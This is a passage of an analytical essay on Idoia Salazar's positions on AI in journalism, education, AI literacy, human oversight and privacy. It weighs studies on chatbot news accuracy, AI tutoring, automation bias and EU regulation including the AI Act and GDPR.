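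The forecast has held up. Ramón Salaverría, who coordinates Iberifier, a Spanish and Portuguese network against disinformation, reached much the same view after ChatGPT had entered newsrooms. He told Escanero (2024), in *Ramón Salaverría, coordinador de IBERIFIER*, that AI will not replace the journalist but will transform the profession for ever. That transformation could include large job losses, since the profession can survive even if a newspaper cuts half its staff.

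The collaboration Salazar predicted makes her later demand harder to meet, because it is unclear who produced a story when a reporter gathers the facts, a model drafts the text and an editor rewrites it. Article 50 requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Given what Altay and Gilardi found, newspapers have a strong reason to use this exemption. If they do, readers will see few labels, and how well readers are protected will depend on whether "reviewed" means checking the facts or only skimming the text.

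The earthquake program shows why even simple automated reporting needs checking. It put data from the US Geological Survey into a template. In June 2017 it reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Santa Barbara that had happened in 1925, because the survey had sent a faulty alert while correcting an old record. Unlike a template, a language model can get the story wrong even when its data are correct.

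*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested how reliably AI assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, including Spain's RTVE, asked the questions and graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

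The broadcasters tested free versions from mid-2025, and models have improved a lot since, so 45% is not a reliable estimate of today's error rate. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because assistants take readers from them. But the test shows a limit of disclosure that remains even with better models. Everyone who asks ChatGPT about the news already knows that a machine is answering, so disclosing this gives them no new information.

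Salazar's call for human oversight is more useful here. She told Sales that humans always tend to trust the technology too much, and that supervision matters most where AI can affect fundamental rights. *Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Fact-Checking* similarly recommends that fact-checkers use AI as an aid and let their professional judgement decide. A newsroom can pay someone to supervise AI, but a reader who asks a chatbot what happened today has to check the answer alone, usually without knowing anything about the event yet.

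## Education, AI literacy and rules for responsible use

In a 2023 interview in *TELOS*, Salazar told Sales that there should be more tools to make users aware of what happens to their data. She was talking about recommendation engines, which suggest videos or purchases based on a person's past behavior, not about ChatGPT. The remark is still her clearest published call for something like AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI systems sensibly and judge what they produce.

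### Banning ChatGPT in class or teaching with it

Salazar appears not to have said in print whether schools should ban ChatGPT, how teachers should set exams, or how the program affects critical thinking, although she is a professor who has directed a university chair on generative AI. The October 2026 campaign comes closest. In it, OdiseIA asks schools, companies and public bodies to preserve human autonomy and learn to work better with AI. That puts her in favor of teaching with AI, but it doesn't help teachers mark essays they suspect ChatGPT wrote.

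Much of the Spanish education sector has taken the same side. The Spanish rectors' conference, which represents 50 public and 26 private universities, met in March 2024 to consider a joint position, and El Mundo (2024) described the mood as favouring teaching students to use AI responsibly over banning it. One person it quoted saw no problem with a student starting with ChatGPT if the student could then defend the topic, because people will work that way anyway. Iraola (2026), in *Adimen artifiziala debekatu?*, covered a conference at the University of the Basque Country under a headline that called banning AI a pure fallacy.

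The usual argument against banning AI in education is that a ban can't work. *La IA en la educación superior* (Lago Ávila and Pérez Hurtado, 2024), written at Salazar's own university, CEU San Pablo, makes this argument by comparing a ban on AI to a ban on the internet. It also cites a survey in which only 15.2% of Spanish university students used any AI tool in 2022, so if a ban is now unworkable, it became so very quickly. But a school can still enforce a ban during exams by holding them in a room without phones, even though it can't police homework.

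Fairness is a better argument against banning chatbots in schools. According to the business school Esade, Liliana Arroyo warned in a talk that removing technology from schools affects pupils differently depending on their families. A child whose parent is an engineer will learn to use a chatbot at home, so a ban mostly keeps that knowledge from other children.

Generative AI makes homework harder to assess. A good essay used to be decent evidence that a student had read something and thought about it. *EurekAI* (2025), Universidad de Navarra's framework for university teaching, describes this change as a break between process and results. Lago Ávila and Pérez Hurtado want teachers to judge how students reached their answer. An academic quoted by Catholic News Agency could no longer tell whether students had done their own work, and hoped that universities would return to debate and conversation.

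That would be a good outcome, but it would take a lot of teachers' time. A fifteen-minute oral exam for each of 200 students takes 50 hours, not counting any discussion of the marks. In *IA en las aulas*, Cuesta García-Romeu (2026) identifies teacher burnout as one of the real dangers of AI in schools, along with dependence on commercial platforms and a quiet loss of professional autonomy. The article, published the day OdiseIA launched its campaign, complains in its title of more story than evidence.

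Salazar's university planned to survey and interview teachers and students during 2024–2025, in a study that Lago Ávila and Pérez Hurtado designed to cover 50 subjects from its 114 degree programmes. In the conclusions of their article, which predates the data, they expect AI tools to significantly improve students' preparation for work. Surveys and interviews would mostly show whether people liked the tools, and students are poor judges of how much a chatbot has taught them.

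### What pupils learn with a chatbot

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. A teacher reviewed a topic in mathematics, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they took an exam without help. One group practised with only their books and notes. A second used a program much like ordinary ChatGPT, built on GPT-4. A third used the same model with guardrails. Teachers had supplied it with the solutions and typical mistakes, and the researchers had told it to give hints and withhold the answer.

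During practice, pupils with the ordinary version scored 48% higher than those with books, and pupils with the guarded tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than the book group, though they did not think they had learned less. Pupils who had used the guarded tutor did about as well as the book group.

The guardrails therefore prevented the harm but produced no measurable gain. The ordinary version of the model answered correctly only about half the time, which is poor by today's standards. Better models make fewer errors but don't stop pupils from copying, and pupils have even less reason to think about an answer that is nearly always right.

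Later trials found gains from carefully designed AI tutors. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues had 194 Harvard physics students take one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. But Harvard students are unusually willing to study, and they took the tests straight after the lessons, so the trial provides little evidence about what an unmotivated fifteen-year-old would remember months later.

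*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), by De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank, studied much less privileged pupils. Secondary pupils in Nigeria used a chatbot in teacher-guided after-school sessions for six weeks and scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than pupils who did not attend. The comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of that gain may come from the additional hours and the teachers. Magisnet's *Nerea Luis* (2026) reports that another specialist from the *TELOS* feature thinks AI personalises learning but does not replace human contact. The Nigerian result fits that view but can't prove it.

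These trials make "ban or teach" look like the wrong choice, because the same model can help or harm pupils depending on whether it gives them the answer. The version they have at home usually does. In July 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that asks questions and gives hints, but pupils can switch it off, and those who most need it presumably will. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), a position paper partly from Alicante, accepts that AI can support learning and warns against unchecked use.

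Schools then depend on whoever controls the settings. The Basque Government's *A guide to using AI in education* lists among the risks the "illusion of learning", which Bastani's pupils had, and control of education by large corporations. In *Cuando la universidad institucionaliza la IA*, Zúñiga Zárate (2026) compares ChatGPT Edu, the version OpenAI sells to universities, with the earlier arrival of Moodle, a platform for online courses. A university can run and alter Moodle itself because it is open-source software, but OpenAI decides how ChatGPT behaves and can change it in the middle of term.

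### How far AI literacy helps

According to IPTC's *AI in Education*, Enrique Barra, a researcher at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, wants students to learn how to use AI effectively, as well as its limitations, its possible biases and the law that governs it. These are reasonable aims and hardly anyone objects to them, but it is unclear how much protection such knowledge gives.

Two experiments suggest that AI literacy helps less than its supporters hope. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2025), Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people solve logic problems with ChatGPT. The participants did better than people normally do without it but overestimated their scores, and those who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. This is a correlation, and confident people may overrate both their knowledge and their answers.

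The second experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), is harder to explain away. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73%, against 85% for the others. The trial was small and used invented cases, and untrained doctors might have done worse. But few employers will give their staff 20 hours of training, and even that left a large gap between the two groups.

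Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies and public bodies that build or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff know enough about them. This literacy duty includes no exam or minimum number of training hours, and the Act attaches no specific fine to it. It covers people who operate AI for an organisation, but not pupils using AI on their phones or most of the users Salazar had in mind.

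In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping companies' AI literacy duty and having governments encourage literacy instead. The EU's data protection authorities objected. The compromise of May 2026 seems to still require companies to support their staff's AI literacy, but not to ensure any particular level of it. As of December 2026, a company that does nothing is probably in breach, though sending staff a short video is probably enough to comply.

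### Supervisors who trust the machine too much

Salazar argues for human oversight because, as she told Sales, AI can act autonomously and people always tend to trust it too much. Nobody will catch its mistakes by default, so organisations need technical safeguards and human supervisors, especially when a system affects fundamental rights, such as by helping decide who gets a job, a loan or police protection.

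The word "always" creates a difficulty, because if people always trust AI too much, so will the people supervising it. Salazar could reply that a supervisor is not an ordinary user. A bank can give a supervisor time, training, the authority to say no and a reason to look for errors, while an applicant who deals only with the machine gets none of these.

Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre tested this kind of supervision in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system that discriminated or one that the researchers had built to be fair. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so they did not filter out the discrimination. A company would appoint people like these as supervisors,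 and Salazar thinks this sort of work needs supervision most.

Since 2007, Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner. It is a statistical questionnaire, far simpler than a chatbot, and officers may change its score. The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the score in 95% of cases. If they change so few scores, their supervision can't be correcting many errors. This doesn't prove that they trust the system too much, because the score may usually be right and they may have nothing better to go on.

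Improving the AI doesn't solve this, and may make it worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the human alone outperformed the AI, and to worsen them when the AI alone outperformed the human. As AI improves, more tasks fall into the second group. Supervising the AI means sometimes overruling it, and on these tasks a supervisor who does so is more likely to be wrong.

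Human oversight can still be useful. In a trial in five British secondary schools, published by Google and the education company Eedi in late 2025, human tutors read every message that an AI tutor drafted before a pupil saw it. They approved about three quarters with little or no editing. Pupils taught this way were somewhat more likely to solve problems on the next topic than pupils taught by human tutors alone. The tutors knew the subject, had one short message to check at a time, and could rewrite it. A bank clerk overseeing 300 loan files with a target to meet works under very different conditions.

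Organisations can also stop relying on people to stay alert on their own. Airports insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans to keep screeners attentive, and a bank could plant bad recommendations among the real ones to see who notices. It could also make staff record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Salazar also asked for technical measures, which work even when nobody is paying attention. For example, an agent that can't spend more than €100 without permission stays within that limit even if its owner trusts it completely. Her argument is stronger when companies rely more on these measures than on a human signature as the safeguard.

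The AI Act deals with part of the objection. Under Article 14, developers of high-risk systems must help supervisors stay aware that they tend to rely too much on the output. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces, two people must generally confirm a match. The doctors in Pakistan already had that awareness, so the second rule looks more promising. Neither rule applies yet, because the May 2026 deal postponed the duties for systems used in areas such as hiring and lending from August 2026 to December 2027.

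### Whether data protection law settles privacy

Salazar is more confident about privacy. She told Sales that consent is very important because most of the data AI uses are personal, but that European law already covers this and should in principle settle the matter if companies comply. She made an exception for recommendation engines, which she thought intruded on people's daily lives when they had not consented beforehand.

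Óscar Corcho, a professor at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, said much the same in the feature. He doubted that AI had made the problem worse, but saw a risk if models had been trained on personal data or if people did not realise they were giving such data to ChatGPT. The remark about bias printed in large type on that spread is his, not Salazar's. Nerea Luis advised users to find out whether a service keeps their documents only briefly or uses them to retrain its model.

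Salazar's position has a lot of merit. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, applies to any technology, so the authorities could use it without waiting for the AI Act. Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there at the end of March 2023, eight months before her answers appeared. The service returned within weeks with clearer information and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

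The condition "if companies comply" is the weak point, because authorities and courts have disagreed about what compliance means. Consent is only one of the regulation's legal grounds, and it hardly works for training a language model because the developer collects text about millions of people who have never used the product and can't ask them all. Companies therefore tend to rely on "legitimate interest", which requires weighing their interests against those of the people concerned.

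Three years after Salazar called the matter settled in principle, lawyers still disagreed about the legal basis for training AI on personal data. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly because it found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. Also in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded that legitimate interest could be a valid basis for training but that regulators had to decide case by case. In May 2025 a court in Cologne let Meta train its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users without asking for their consent, though users could object.

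Some rights are also hard to apply to a language model. In 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children, along with true details about his family. The GDPR gives people a right to have false data about them corrected. In a database, someone can find the entry and change it, but a language model has no such entry, only billions of numbers that together made the sentence likely. The developer can block the sentence or retrain the model, but can't easily show that the falsehood is gone.

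Ramón López de Mántaras thought the problem predated AI. He told Sales that many people seemed to have given up their privacy years ago, when they accepted phones and supposedly free services designed to hook them, and that civil society had to organise. If he is right, even perfect compliance would leave much unresolved, because people can consent to almost anything by tapping a button. Salazar's awareness tools would help only if people read what they display, and the history of cookie banners suggests that many won't.

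### Responsible companies or democratic control

Salazar also told Sales that the effort to regulate competently must grow as the technology evolves, and that more and more companies were willing to adopt the rules once they applied. The AI Act's timetable has been poor. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before passing it. Under the revised dates, the main requirements for AI systems that sort job applications will take effect more than six and a half years after the proposal.

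She was less hopeful about companies in her answer for MIT Sloan Management Review. She granted that some leading technology companies and heavily regulated industries had started to manage AI-specific risks. But she thought most organisations were still at an early stage, and that the technology was spreading faster than their ability to control it. One of the causes she gave was the lack of widely accepted standards. The Commission has since used the late arrival of technical standards, which would tell companies how to comply with the AI Act, to justify postponing the Act's high-risk duties.

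This answer is in tension with the rest of her programme, which relies on companies to adopt ethical criteria early, supervise their systems and obey privacy law. She also believes that most of them aren't ready to manage the risks. Presumably she expects regulation to force the slow ones to catch up, which would resolve the tension. Until that happens, the public depends on companies that act voluntarily.

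Francesca Bria, an Italian economist and former chief technology officer of Barcelona, takes a different approach. In October 2026, less than two months before the general election, the international experts who had advised the Spanish government on AI ended two years of work with a manifesto demanding more democratic control of the technology (del Castillo, 2026, *Francesca Bria*). Bria argued that Spain had led on a social approach to AI but could not take that lead for granted.

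Salazar would probably agree with much of such a demand, since a law is a form of democratic control and she is campaigning for society to agree on its values first. But the two positions differ on who should decide. Informed users can only choose among the products that companies, however responsible, decide to offer. Democratic control would give some of those decisions to people whom voters can remove. It also has drawbacks, because parliaments are slow, as the AI Act shows, and a government that controls AI can also misuse it.

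Even a pupil who fully understands language models can't stop a school's AI tutor from offering the answer at the first sign of difficulty, and the company that sells the tutor may find that pupils prefer it that way. A regional education authority could refuse to buy it unless it has guardrails that pupils can't switch off. Barcelona used its contracts in a similar way while Bria worked there, requiring suppliers such as Vodafone to hand over the data they gathered in providing public services.
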